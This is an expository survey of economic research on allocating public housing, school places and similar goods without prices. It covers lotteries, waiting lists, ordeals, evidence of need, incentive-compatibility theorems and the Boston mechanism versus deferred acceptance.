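Offices often know an applicant's income, family size or disability, and can use this information to group applicants and offer each group a different menu. Tokarski divides the problem of choosing these menus into two stages. The office first works out the best menu for each group for any stock of goods that group might receive, and then divides the total stock among the groups.

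In the best division, each group gets either some of every good or nothing at all. Tokarski assumes that every group includes some people who care about almost nothing except one particular good. If their group received none of that good, they would get only goods they hardly value. Giving them a small amount of their favourite instead would please them just as much and free the other goods for someone else.

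A group gets nothing if, for each good, even the members who value it most value it less than the average member of some other group does. A group is sure to get something if it values some goods so much more than the other groups do that the gain from giving it those goods outweighs the loss from also giving it the rest of the goods.

Another way to use this information is to run a single pseudomarket and give needier groups larger budgets. Tokarski shows that this is almost never exactly optimal. Everyone faces the same prices, so a larger budget increases the amount a group can buy of every good in the same proportion. But if wheelchair users value adapted flats far more than other applicants do, the office would want to improve their chances of getting those flats in particular.

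The same applies to the budgets that Feeding America gives food banks. Food banks in farming regions may get plenty of fresh produce from local growers but little shelf-stable food, so Tokarski suggests reserving some of the latter for them. The charity could also offer mixed loads, which would sell at a discount. This would help needier food banks if those with few local donors are also less particular about what they receive.

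### Waiting lists and lotteries for flats

Flats and applicants arrive continually, so many housing offices use waiting lists or repeated lotteries. Tokarski shows that the model also describes these systems once they reach a steady state, if each person's expected time in a flat replaces her probability of getting one. A separate waiting list for each building is equivalent to the menu of single goods, because popular buildings have longer waits. Tokyo's public housing similarly holds a separate lottery for each district, and each applicant must choose one.

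Tokarski proposes adding a priority list for people who agree to take any suitable flat. In equilibrium this list would be shorter, so applicants could give up a say in where they live to get a flat sooner. The list could reach people whose need is hard to document, such as those staying in insecure informal arrangements, if their situation makes them willing to live anywhere.

Some existing systems reward flexibility, even if their designers did not intend it. *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation*, by Arnosti and Shi, compares two of them. New York holds an independent lottery for each new development, and people can enter as many as they like. In Providence, Rhode Island, applicants for public housing join one waiting list and lose their place if they refuse an offer. Arnosti and Shi prove that in their model each type of applicant has the same chance of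 a flat, and the same quality of match, under either system.

This happens because, in both systems, an applicant considering a flat cares only about how likely she is to get another chance before she leaves the city or stops being eligible. If another chance is unlikely, she accepts almost any flat better than her current home. People with the worst homes therefore accept the most offers and get flats more often, but many tenants end up in buildings that suit them poorly.

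Arnosti and Shi's alternative is a common lottery, in which each applicant draws one number that sets her priority for every development. Applicants with good numbers can wait for a flat that suits them, so tenants are better matched. Those with bad numbers know at once that they won't get a flat. However, if applicants stay eligible for a long time, nearly everyone with a good number eventually finds a flat she likes, whether or not she needs it much, so the winners are close to a random sample of applicants.

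Arnosti and Shi show that when many applicants have little need, every rule that treats applicants alike faces a trade-off between matching people to suitable flats and targeting those in need. In *How (Not) to Allocate Affordable Housing* (2019), they argue that a housing office can offer more choice and largely make up for the loss in targeting by using what it can observe about applicants.

### Are needier applicants less choosy?

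In *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, Waldinger (2019) studied 1,726 applications for family public housing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 2010 and 2014. Applicants first chose up to three of 13 developments. Later, the housing authority told them their position on each list and asked for a final choice. There were about five applicants for each vacancy, and average waits ranged from 1.6 to 3.75 years.

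People who had made the same first choices received different information about waiting times, partly by chance. Waldinger used their reactions to help estimate how they weighed a preferred development against a longer wait. A 1% longer remaining wait reduced the probability of choosing a development by about 4%.

The estimates suggest that needier applicants are less choosy. Half of the applicants preferred every development to their current housing. These applicants had much lower incomes than the others, and worse alternatives in ways the data did not record. Another 15% would accept at most three developments.

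Waldinger then simulated a rule that offers each applicant the first available flat and removes her from the list if she refuses.

| | Choice of development | No choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average tenant income | $18,252 | $16,903 |
| Tenants in their first-choice development | 52% | 8% |

Removing choice lowered the average income of tenants by 7%, but also lowered the value of each flat to its tenant by more than 30%, measured as an equivalent payment. Giving priority to lower-income applicants improved targeting with little effect on how well tenants were matched. Waldinger concludes that an office should use such priorities first, and remove choice only if it places a very high value on helping the poorest. Los Angeles gives no choice but favours applicants who are economically self-sufficient. In Cambridge, that combination would have been worse than some alternative however much weight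 the office gave to the poor. The simulations assume that people don't change their incomes to gain priority.

The rule Waldinger simulated takes choice away from everyone, whereas Tokarski's priority list would leave it to those who want it. The list would therefore do less harm through poor matches, but Waldinger did not simulate it. The estimated benefits of choice may also depend on how need is modeled. Arnosti and Shi point out that Waldinger and others model the value of a person's current housing using the logarithm of income, which makes extreme need rare. They suggest checking whether choice still raises welfare if extreme need is assumed to be more common.

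Evidence from a larger programme also links need to flexibility. *Where to Build Affordable Housing?* (Cook, Li and Binder, 2024) studies flats built with the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit, whose rents and income limits are the same across a city. It combines tax records, addresses and census surveys for the 50 largest US metropolitan areas from 2010 to 2018, and ranks neighbourhoods by schools, jobs, transport, poverty and upward mobility. Tenants in the top quarter of neighbourhoods had higher long-run incomes than those in the bottom quarter and were twice as likely to live in a household headed by a college graduate.

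Cook and colleagues estimated a model of the Chicago area from where people lived and when they moved, because they did not observe applications. In this model, many households with moderate need apply only in the best neighbourhoods, where they crowd out people who would live anywhere. Developers also favour applicants with higher incomes, but replacing their discretion with a fair lottery lowers tenants' average income by only 4%. Most of the difference between neighbourhoods therefore seems to come from who applies. Tokarski cites an earlier version of this work as finding that lower-income households are more willing to give up a preferred flat for a better chance of an offer somewhere.

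These studies support a list for people who will take any flat, at least in American cities, but the pattern does not hold everywhere. Waldinger cites a study of Michigan hunting licences in which letting people choose their site improved both matching and targeting.

### Checking claims with imperfect evidence

An office can also look for evidence of need, such as a medical assessment or an inspection of a damaged house. Such evidence is rarely conclusive. Pereyra and Silva work out how best to combine it with what people say about themselves.

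In one example, the half of the people in high need value a good flat at 4 and a basic one at 2, while the low-need half value them at 2 and 1. Both groups therefore value a good flat twice as much as a basic one. There are enough good flats for half of the people and enough basic flats for everyone. The office sees a score between 0 and 1 for each person, and people in greater need tend to score higher. A high-need person scores below *s* with probability *s*², and a low-need person scores above *s* with probability (1 − *s*)².

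The average value is 2.25 if the office ignores the scores and draws lots, and 2.375 if it gives good flats to everyone who scores at least 0.5. The office can raise the average further by asking people to choose one of two tracks before anyone knows the scores.

| | Good flat | Basic flat | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track A | score of 0.64 or more | score below 0.64 | never |
| Track B | score of 0.36 or more | score from 0.15 to 0.36 | score below 0.15 |

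Track B makes it easier to get a good flat but carries a risk of getting nothing. A high-need person who chooses it has an 87% chance of a good flat and only a 2% chance of nothing. A low-need person would have a 28% chance of nothing, which leaves her indifferent between the tracks and so willing to choose track A. Average value rises to 2.415, compared with 2.5 if the office knew everyone's need. The tracks work because people in need are more confident that the evidence will support them.

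With more than two levels of need, the best rule still offers a choice of tracks, each with an upper threshold for a good flat and a lower one for a basic flat. People with greater need choose tracks whose thresholds are closer together.

The rule depends on the risk of getting nothing. Pereyra and Silva show that if the office has to give everyone a flat, it can do no better than rely on the scores alone. The rule therefore leaves some flats empty and turns away a few people in great need who happen to score badly. It also assumes that people cannot change their scores but know how their need is likely to affect those scores. An applicant who wrongly expects an inspector to overlook her damage might choose the safe track and lose her best chance of a good flat.

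### When queues and paperwork select the needy

An office can also require people to spend time or effort to apply, which economists call an ordeal. Those who expect to gain little from a flat then drop out. Arnosti and Shi show that if the ordeal is an equal burden for everyone, an office can increase it until every remaining applicant can be housed. If people also stay eligible for a long time, nearly all the flats go to those with the worst alternatives.

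Unlike a payment, however, the effort benefits nobody. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 identical places, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A lottery yields an average value of 5 per place. To reduce the number of applicants to 100, an ordeal must impose a burden of 5 on each applicant. The places then go to people who value them at 7.5 on average, but subtracting the burden leaves only 2.5.

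An ordeal does much better than a lottery when a few people have extreme needs. Suppose there are 20 places, 20 people who value a place at 100 and 180 who value one at 5. A lottery yields an average value of 14.5 per place, while an ordeal with a burden slightly greater than 5 yields nearly 95 after subtracting that burden.

Arnosti and Shi prove a similar result for the trade-off between matching and targeting when some applicants' current homes are at least as good as the best-matched flat. Let F(*x*) be the share of people whose current home is worth less than *x*, and *f*(*x*) the density at *x*. If F/*f* rises with *x*, extreme need is rare and good matching matters more, whereas targeting matters more if F/*f* falls. They think matching probably matters more in New York's housing lotteries, because eligible people have similar incomes and most would find the new flats attractive.

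Waiting does not cost everyone the same, however. At a clinic where patients queue for same-day appointments, an appointment might be worth $60 to an ill shop worker who loses $20 for each hour away from work, and $30 to a healthier retiree who values an hour at $5. A four-hour queue costs the worker $80 and the retiree $20, so the worker goes home and the retiree stays. If both valued their time at $10 an hour, the queue would cost each of them $40, and only the worker would stay.

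A queue therefore selects people by the benefit they expect relative to the value of their time. It reaches the needy when people's needs differ more than the value of their time does, or when those in need have more time to spare. It selects people with spare time when the needy have inflexible jobs, small children or an illness that makes queuing difficult. Arnosti and Shi note that forms have a similar problem if wealthier applicants are better at filling them in. According to Cook and colleagues, studies of different programmes have reached different conclusions about whether ordeals such as queues and forms help or harm targeting.

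Waiting at home on a list is different, because people can do other things in the meantime. How hard the wait is depends mainly on their situation while they wait, so a long list for an attractive building is easiest for people who already have a decent home. In Cambridge, higher-income applicants chose developments with slightly longer average waits. Arnosti and Shi add that waiting lists favour people who will remain eligible for longer, while people who may soon have to leave do better in a lottery.

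Clinics and public offices can use each of these methods to allocate appointments, by offering earlier slots to people who will see any doctor or go to any branch, using a nurse's assessment as evidence of urgency, or making people queue. None of the housing studies examined appointments, and their results may not carry over. A seriously ill patient might accept any doctor to be seen sooner, or might insist on the one specialist who knows her case. A clinic could compare the later diagnoses of patients who accepted any doctor with those of patients who waited for a particular one. If the first group was more urgently ill, the early slots are going to those in greater need.

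## Why do most rules still ask only for rankings?

Rankings leave out useful information, but under random priority nobody can gain by lying about their ranking. A rule that uses intensities also has to give people a reason to report them honestly, which is difficult without money.

David Gale conjectured in 1987 that honesty, efficiency and fairness conflict in allocating indivisible goods without money. Zhou proved a stronger version in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems* (1990). With three or more people, no rule can be all three of strategy-proof, ex ante efficient and symmetric, meaning that any two people with the same utilities get the same expected utility.

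*Note on Gale's conjecture in one-sided matching problems* (Anno, 2024) gives a short proof of a slightly more general result. The proof is easiest to follow with three people. Suppose a rule has all three properties, and Ann, Ben and Cal each want flat A and see no value in B or C. By symmetry, each has a one-third chance of getting A.

Now suppose Cal also values C a little. Nobody else wants C, so an efficient rule gives it to him whenever he doesn't get A. His chance of A must stay at one third. If it rose, he would have gained by falsely claiming to value C. If it fell, he would gain by hiding a slight enough interest in C. The same argument applies if Ben comes to value B. Ben then has a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B, while Ann, who still wants only A, has a one-third chance of each flat.

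Finally, suppose Ann also values B, but not exactly as much as Ben does. Whichever of them values B more must have no chance of getting C, because otherwise the two could make a trade like Nora and Omar's. Neither of them must be able to gain by pretending to want only A, or by pretending to value B when they don't. Only one table meets all these conditions.

| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
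| Ann or Ben, whoever values B more | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| The other of the two | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cal | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Whoever reports the higher value for B gets it twice as often and gives up only some chance of getting C, which neither person wants. The other person would therefore exaggerate their value for B, so the rule isn't strategy-proof.

An office can choose a rule with any two of the three properties (strategy-proofness, efficiency and symmetry). Letting people pick in a fixed order is strategy-proof and efficient but favours those who pick first. A pseudomarket with equal budgets is efficient and symmetric but open to manipulation, though less so in large markets. The equal lottery is strategy-proof and symmetric but leaves mutually beneficial trades unmade.

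Even when everyone ranks the goods the same way, strategy-proofness and efficiency still conflict with some fairness requirements. Anno (2023) proves in *Efficient and Strategy-proof Cardinal Rules on a Restricted Domain* that no strategy-proof and efficient rule is then envy-free, or even guarantees each person as much expected utility as the equal lottery. For more than three people, it is still unknown whether such a rule can be symmetric in this case.

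None of this is a reason to prefer rankings to intensities. Random priority gives up efficiency to keep the other two properties, and a rule that used intensities could do the same.

### When honesty rules out intensities

For rules without lotteries, strategy-proofness prevents a person's intensities from affecting which good she gets. If two reports with the same ranking brought her different goods, she would send the one that brought the better good, even if it misstated her intensities.

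Rules that use lotteries can take preference intensities into account and still make honest reporting optimal. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example for one person who values her best good at 1, her worst at 0 and the middle one at *v*. If she reports *v*, she gets the best good with probability 1/2 − *v*²/4, the middle one with probability *v*/2, and otherwise the worst. If she reports *w* instead, she loses (*v* − *w*)²/4 on average, so she does best by reporting *v*. The table applies this to Nora, whose *v* is 0.4, and Omar, whose *v* is 0.8.

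| | A | B | C | Worth to Nora | Worth to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for *v* = 0.4 | 46% | 20% | 34% | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Lottery for *v* = 0.8 | 34% | 40% | 26% | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Ehlers and colleagues then show that a further condition, uniform continuity, excludes all such rules. Continuity means that small enough changes in a report lead to small changes in the lottery. Uniform continuity also requires "small enough" to be the same size for all reports with the same ranking, however small the numbers in them.

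The proof relies on the scale of a person's utilities being arbitrary. A continuous, strategy-proof rule gives Nora the same lottery if she divides all her utilities by 1,000 and reports 0.001, 0.0004 and 0. Omar's lottery also stays the same if he reports 0.001, 0.0008 and 0. These two reports are almost identical, so uniform continuity requires the lotteries to be almost identical too. Dividing by ever larger numbers brings the reports as close together as we like, so the two lotteries must be exactly the same, and the rule ignores intensities.

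It is reasonable to want small slips in a report to have small effects, but in the proof, Nora's and Omar's reports count as close only because the numbers are tiny. The two still differ as much as ever in how they value B. If the office fixes the scale at 0 to 1, the rule in the table is uniformly continuous and still uses intensities. Carroll (2018) also calls the condition strong in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, and points out that extending it across different rankings would force the rule to ignore all reports.

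When the rule allocates goods to several people, the theorem also requires the rule to be non-bossy, meaning that nobody can change what others get without changing what she gets herself. Otherwise Nora's intensities could affect Omar's lottery, even though they can't affect her own.

Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, require only ordinary continuity on a fixed scale. They prove that, with three people, any rule that meets this condition and is strategy-proof, non-bossy and ex ante efficient must be ordinal. Nobody knows whether this holds for more people. The result has little bearing on fair lotteries, because it covers only rules that favour some people over others. A symmetric ordinal rule gives Nora, Omar and Pia equal chances of every flat, which is not ex ante efficient.

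### Groups, audits and social rankings

An office might also worry that people will coordinate their reports. A rule is group strategy-proof if no group can misreport together in a way that helps one of its members and harms none. *Ordinal Simplicity in Discrete Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Ünver, 2025) proves that all such rules are ordinal.

Suppose Ann picks a flat first. If she says that she strongly prefers her first choice to her second, Ben picks next, and otherwise Cal does. This rule uses Ann's intensities, and nobody can gain by lying on their own. But Ann could help Ben by exaggerating, without getting a worse flat herself. Group strategy-proofness rules out such favours, so the rule can't use her reported intensities.

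This argument works for rules without lotteries, but random priority itself fails the test when judged before the draw. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben rank the four flats A, B, C, D, while Cal and Dee rank them B, A, D, C. Suppose Ann and Ben falsely move C up to second place, and Cal and Dee do the same with D. Ann and Ben then each get A or C with equal probability, and Cal and Dee likewise each get B or D. All four do better than they would by being honest. An office that accepts random priority therefore already accepts some risk of coordinated lying.

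Pycia and Ünver also prove that a rule is ordinal if it always chooses the best assignment according to an Arrovian social welfare function. Such a function ranks whole assignments and always puts a single one first. It never ranks an assignment below one that is worse for someone and better for no one, and it compares two assignments only by how each person ranks those two. This last condition excludes adding up utilities, because a sum depends on how much better one assignment is for each person. The theorem therefore gives an office that wants to maximise total welfare no reason to use rankings.

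A more practical argument for rankings is that the result should be easy to check. Pycia and Ünver (2022), in *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design*, call a rule auditable if an outsider can disprove a false outcome by learning only how people compare it with one alternative, which reveals little about their other preferences. According to Pycia and Ünver (2024), in *Ordinal Simplicity and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design*, strategy-proof rules that are simple to audit are ordinal, meaning they use only rankings.

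Basteck shows that, even when an office collects full utilities, random priority is the only rule that treats equals alike, is ex post efficient and satisfies probabilistic monotonicity. Probabilistic monotonicity requires that an assignment's probability not fall when reports change so that the assignment ranks at least as high as before for everyone. If only intensities change, every assignment keeps its place in everyone's ranking, so no probability may fall. Because the probabilities sum to one, none may rise either, which means that this condition, too, excludes intensities from the start.

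### When the goal depends only on rankings

Some offices have goals, such as ordinal efficiency, that depend only on rankings. Carroll shows that even these offices may need to learn something about preference intensities.

| Her ranking | Lottery the office wants |
|---|---|
| a, d, b, c | a or d, with equal chances |
| b, c, a, d | b or c, with equal chances |
| a, b, c, d | either of these |

The office can achieve this by letting her choose between the two lotteries, but not by asking only for her ranking. People with the third ranking disagree about which lottery is better, because some care mostly about getting a and others mostly about avoiding d. Whichever lottery the rule assigned to that ranking, some of them would report a different ranking to get the other one.

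Carroll then finds conditions under which rankings are enough. People may be unsure of their own intensities, and others may know something relevant. For example, a family might care more about getting into a school if it knew what another family has heard about the teaching. If some truthful rule can achieve the office's goal no matter how people's intensities depend on what others know, a rule that uses only rankings can achieve it too.

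The main theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. This fits voting but not housing, where a person is indifferent between all assignments that give her the same flat. Carroll extends the result to such cases by requiring the rule to also work for people who don't maximise expected utility. The argument for rankings is therefore about robustness, and it applies only to goals that can be stated using rankings. Carroll accepts that a planner who cares about total utility should collect intensities.

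### An honest rule that uses intensities

Abebe, Cole and colleagues (2019), in *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching*, designed a strategy-proof rule that uses people's full utilities. They compare its results with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of people's gains in expected utility over the equal lottery. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant multiplies every product by that constant, so the solution stays the same and the office doesn't need to put people's utilities on a common scale.

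Ordinal rules can treat some people very badly by this standard. Suppose 99 of 100 people rank the same flat first, and each of them has a different second choice. For 98 of them, the second choice is nearly as good, but the other one places almost no value on any flat except her first choice. The hundredth person is happy with any flat except the popular one. The Nash bargaining solution gives the popular flat to the person who values almost nothing else, and everyone else gets a flat they value highly. Rankings don't show which of the 99 she is, so under an ordinal rule her chance of getting it is at most 1 in 99 in the worst case.

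The new rule keeps people honest by adapting an earlier one called partial allocation, which charges each person for the harm her presence does to others. The charge is a loss of probability. Let *g* be Ann's gain when the product of gains is as large as possible, let *P* be the product of everyone else's gains in that solution, and let *Q* be what their product would be if Ann were absent. Ann keeps only a fraction *P*/*Q* of her lottery, so she ends up with a gain of

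*g* × *P* / *Q*.

The numerator is the product that the rule maximises, and her report can't affect *Q*, so she does best by reporting her true utilities.

A simplified example uses utilities in place of gains. Ann wants only flat A, while Ben values A at 1 and B at 1/2. The product of their utilities is largest when Ann gets A and Ben gets B. Ben would have got A without Ann, so her presence halves his utility, and she therefore keeps only a half chance of A. Ben's presence does not reduce Ann's utility, so he keeps B for certain.

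If Ben pretended to want only A, the rule would first give him and Ann each a half chance of each flat. His presence would now halve Ann's utility, so he would keep only half of his lottery, a quarter chance of A and a quarter chance of B. These chances are worth 0.375 to him, compared with 0.5 if he is honest.

In this example Ann gets nothing half the time, even though flat A is then empty. Abebe and colleagues avoid this by serving people in rounds:

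1. The office draws half of the people at random and runs partial allocation for them, using all the goods still available.
2. Each of them gets half of the resulting probabilities, and an equal lottery over the available goods fills the rest. There is enough for this because only half of the people are being served.
3. The office repeats these steps with the remaining people and goods. Once fewer than four people are left, they share the remaining goods equally.

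A person drawn in the first round expects the value of the equal lottery plus *P*/(2*Q*) times her bargaining gain. The fraction *P*/*Q* is always at least 37%, so she keeps between 18% and 50% of that gain. Her report doesn't affect when she is drawn, so reporting her preferences honestly is still her best strategy.

The rule gives up a lot to encourage honest reports. Equal lotteries fill the gaps in people's probabilities, so people may still have useful trades to make. Those drawn late may also find that the best goods are gone. With only three people, the rule is just the equal lottery, so it doesn't help Nora and Omar.

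Its guarantee is also modest. Each person gets at least 1/(10.9*ρ*) of her utility in the Nash bargaining solution, where *ρ* measures how much someone's bargaining utility can fall when other people leave. In theory *ρ* can grow with the number of people, though more slowly than any power of it. In Abebe and colleagues' experiments it never exceeded 1, which makes the guarantee about 9%. Random priority guarantees each of *n* people at least 1/*n* of the same utility, which is at least as good for up to ten people but only 1% for 100.

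This result is consistent with the earlier finding that no truthful rule can guarantee more than the order of 1/√*n* of the best total welfare, because Abebe and colleagues compare each person with her own benchmark rather than measuring the total. Their rule mainly protects people like the one who cares about a single flat.

### Can people report their intensities?

Even an honest person may not know her intensities well enough to report them. With ten schools, a parent has to find eight points of indifference like Nora's 40%, one for each school between her first and last choices. *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers) mentions this difficulty as a reason for basing assignments on rankings. Answers can also depend on how the question is asked. *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities* (Gerasimou, 2026) cites voting experiments in which the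 results changed with the numerical scale used to rate candidates. Budish and Kessler's experiment at Wharton suggests that reporting errors reduce the benefit of using intensities but need not eliminate it.

An office can also learn how strongly people hold their preferences without asking for numbers. It can offer them a single choice, such as between the two queues for flats, or between a certain place at a middling school and a gamble on the best one. Such choices can reflect people's circumstances as well as their tastes, since a family that could pay for a private school loses less if the gamble fails.

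### Asking which improvement is larger

Gerasimou proposes asking people for more than a ranking but less than a set of numbers. The office asks questions such as "Do you prefer A to B more than you prefer C to D?" The answers produce a second ranking, which orders the improvements from one good to another. With three flats there are three improvements, which Nora and Omar rank as follows.

| | Largest improvement | Second | Smallest |
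|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | from C to A | from B to A | from C to B |
| Omar | from C to A | from C to B | from B to A |

Suppose Pia gets C, and the office must decide who gets A and who gets B. Nora ranks the improvement from B to A second on her list, and Omar ranks it last on his, so Nora should get A.

This conclusion depends on an assumption about comparing people. The office compares where improvements stand on different people's lists and treats the one placed higher as the stronger preference. Gerasimou assumes that nobody ranks two improvements equally, so all the lists have the same length. Gerasimou argues that if the lists contain everything the office knows about people's welfare, giving some lists more weight than others is hard to justify.

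Gerasimou defines intensity-efficiency by comparing ex post efficient assignments. The comparison between two assignments considers each pair of people who swap goods with each other from one assignment to the other. One assignment intensity-dominates the other if, in every such pair, it gives the good they both prefer to someone who prefers it at least as strongly as the other person does, and strictly more strongly in at least one pair. An ex post efficient assignment is intensity-efficient if no other ex post efficient assignment intensity-dominates it.

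In the earlier example of three students, it would be enough to ask each student whether the step from school 2 to school 1 is bigger than the step from school 3 to school 2. Students 1 and 2 would say yes, and student 3 would say no. Under intensity-efficiency, student 3 then goes to school 2, and a coin toss can decide which of the other two gets school 1. This is the assignment that raised everyone's expected utility from 1/3 to 0.4.

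However, the lists can miss differences of degree. If one person values the middle flat, B, at 0.1 and another values it at 0.4, both find the step from B to A larger than the step from C to B, so their lists are identical. Yet they could both gain by trading probabilities.

The comparison also ignores absolute need. In one of Gerasimou's examples, one football fan values tickets for three matches at $2,000, $1,500 and $800, and another values them at $100, $40 and $20. A third fan likes the third match best and gets that ticket. Maximizing the total valuation gives the first fan the ticket to the first match, because he values it $500 more than the second match, while the second fan values it only $60 more. Intensity-efficiency gives it to the second fan, because the gap between the first two matches is the larger of the two gaps in his valuations and the smaller of the two in the first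 fan's. That seems right if the first fan's valuations are higher only because he is richer, but not if the match matters more to him.

An intensity-efficient assignment always exists with three people and three goods, but there may be none with four of each, because dominance can be cyclic. Gerasimou gives an example where four people rank four goods alike and each of the 24 possible assignments is dominated by another, though simulations suggest that such cases are very rare. The length of the lists is a bigger practical problem. Ten goods produce 45 improvements and 100 goods produce 4,950, so the method suits allocations with few goods.

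The questions are easier to answer than requests for numbers, but people can still gain by misreporting their intensities. This is true of Gerasimou's extension of random priority, which either keeps the original result or replaces it with an assignment that intensity-dominates it. Suppose Omar picks first and takes A, Nora takes B, and Pia is left with C. If Omar and Nora answer honestly, the office can improve the assignment by swapping their flats. Omar can prevent the swap by claiming that the step from B to A matters more to him than the step from C to B. Under the two queues, he would have to accept a greater risk of a late flat to back up this claim, but here he gives up nothing by making it.

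## How much do intensities matter in real school choice?

Most of the evidence on how much intensities matter comes from school choice, because several cities have used the Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance. Under this rule, the lists families submit depend on how strongly they prefer one school to another. Boston used it until 2005. Researchers have compared it with deferred acceptance in theory, in laboratories and in data on real applicants. A recent study of Seattle estimates what a district could gain by using intensities directly.

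### The cost of listing a popular school first

In the first round of the Boston mechanism, each school considers only the students who listed it first. It admits them in order of priority, using a lottery to break ties, until it runs out of students or seats. These places are final. In the second round, rejected students apply to the schools they listed second, which can admit them only if seats are left. Later rounds continue down the lists in the same way.

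Suppose 300 students all like Ash School best, then Beech, then Cedar. Each school has 100 seats, and nobody has priority. If 200 students list Ash first and 100 list Beech first, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Ash | Beech | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 apply, 100 get in | 100 apply, 100 get in | nobody applies |
| 2 | full | 100 apply, nobody gets in | nobody applies |
| 3 | full | full | 100 apply, 100 get in |

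Students who list Ash first have a 50% chance of Ash and a 50% chance of Cedar, because Beech is full by the time they reach it. Students who list Beech first are sure to get it. If Ash is worth 1 and Cedar 0, a student should list Beech first when it is worth more than 0.5 to her. Her list therefore shows whether she values Beech above or below 0.5, which her true ranking would not show. Under deferred acceptance, a student rejected by Ash has the same chance at Beech as if she had listed it first. Everyone can then safely list Ash first, and each student has a one-third chance of each school.

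Many parents understood this. Che and colleagues quote a Boston parents' group that advised putting an undersubscribed school first, or following a popular first choice with a less popular "safe" second one. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report that when Boston was considering deferred acceptance, one parent complained that it "takes away the little power that parents have to prioritize".

### When the Boston mechanism is better for everyone

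In the 2011 published version of their paper, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues give a result that supports the parent's argument. They assume that all students rank the schools the same way and that nobody has priority. Each student knows her own utilities, but only the distribution of other students' utilities. In equilibrium, each student submits the list that is best for her given how the others choose theirs. The equilibrium is symmetric if students with the same utilities choose in the same way. They prove that in any symmetric equilibrium of the Boston mechanism, every student's expected utility is at least as high as under deferred acceptance.

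To see why, suppose Ann ignores her own utilities and submits the list that a student drawn at random from the population would submit. Her chance of each school is then the average chance across all students. With 300 students and 100 seats at each school, that average is one third, which is also her chance under deferred acceptance. Ann could always choose her list this way, so the list she does choose must be worth at least as much to her. A similar argument showed earlier that pooling is the worst incentive-compatible way to hand out a given set of flats.

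Real students' rankings of schools agree only partly, but the agreement can be strong. In the Boston data mentioned earlier, only 8 of 26 schools had more first-choice applicants than seats. Those rankings are probably close to families' true preferences, because Boston already used deferred acceptance by then and had told families they could safely rank schools honestly. Che and colleagues note that nobody knows how far the theorem extends to students with different rankings.

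A student may also make a risky first choice because she has a good fallback, not because she has a strong preference. In the earlier three-student example, student 3 values the schools at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and gets 0.4 by listing school 2 first. Suppose she also has a place at a private school worth 0.3 to her. If she lists school 1 first, like the others, she has an equal chance of school 1, school 2 and the private school, which is worth 0.43 on average. This is more than 0.4, so she lists school 1 first, and the expected value for each of the other two students falls from 0.4 back to 1/3.

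Some evidence suggests that families behave this way. Che and colleagues cite a study of New Haven, Connecticut, in which students with outside options were more likely to list oversubscribed, highly rated schools. The difference disappeared when the city switched to deferred acceptance. In Barcelona, only 4% of schools are private, but 14% of families who made risky applications and missed their preferred public school enrolled in a private one.

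### Priorities and target schools

Most districts give some students priority, for example because they live near a school. *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare* (Troyan, 2012) shows that some students with priority can do better under deferred acceptance. In one example, three students compete for three schools with one seat each, and all rank the schools the same way. One student has priority at the second-ranked school, which is worth 0.9 to her on a scale from 0 to 1.

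Under the Boston mechanism, she uses her priority by listing the middle school first, and gets a utility of 0.9. If she listed the best school first, somebody else might take the middle school in the first round. Under deferred acceptance, she can try for the best school without giving up her priority at the middle one. She gets the best school with probability 1/3 and the middle one otherwise, for an expected utility of 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.93.

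Students without priority may gain from the Boston mechanism in such cases. In an example from Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, three of six students have priority at their local school. Four students do better under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance, one does worse and one does equally well. The largest gain goes to a student with no priority, who secures a place at the middle school by listing it first. Her expected utility rises from 0.245 to 0.45.

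Troyan suggests comparing the rules before students know either their utilities or their priorities. If all students rank the schools the same way and are equally likely to have each priority, the Boston mechanism again gives everyone at least as much expected utility as deferred acceptance or any other strategy-proof rule that treats students alike. This comparison suits a district that is choosing a rule for many years, but not a family that already knows it has priority and would lose from the Boston mechanism.

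Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2008), in *Expanding "Choice" in School Choice*, propose a compromise, called choice-augmented deferred acceptance:

1. Each student ranks the schools and names one of them as her target.
2. The office draws two lottery numbers for each student. Where students have equal priority at a school, those who named it as their target come first, in the order of their first numbers. The others follow, in the order of their second numbers.
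3. The office runs deferred acceptance with the true rankings and these priority lists.

In the three-student example, everyone reports the same ranking. Students 1 and 2 name school 1 as their target, and student 3 names school 2. One of the first two gets school 1. The other then applies to school 2, but student 3 comes first there because she named it. Each student gets an expected utility of 0.4, as under the Boston mechanism, but nobody has to misstate her ranking.

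A student's target affects only how ties in priority are broken, so it never overrides another student's priority and has no effect when there are no ties. A student always does best to report her true ranking, but she still has to guess what others will do when she chooses a target. The second lottery number gives a student who was unlucky at her target a new chance at other schools.

The more students name Ash, the less each of them improves her chance of a place there by giving up precedence at Beech. In a model with very many students and no priorities, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues show that this effect leaves no mutually beneficial trades of chances at the schools that more students name than can attend. Ordinary deferred acceptance can guarantee this for at most two schools. However, each student can name only one school, so the rule uses only a small part of the information in her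 utilities.

### What people do in experiments

Researchers don't know students' true preferences in the field, but they can set participants' preferences in a laboratory by paying them different amounts depending on which school they get. Che and colleagues report that in one part of a 2006 experiment by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez, fewer than 14% of participants reported their true preferences under the Boston mechanism, compared with 72% under deferred acceptance. Nearly all later experiments also found less truthful reporting under the Boston mechanism.

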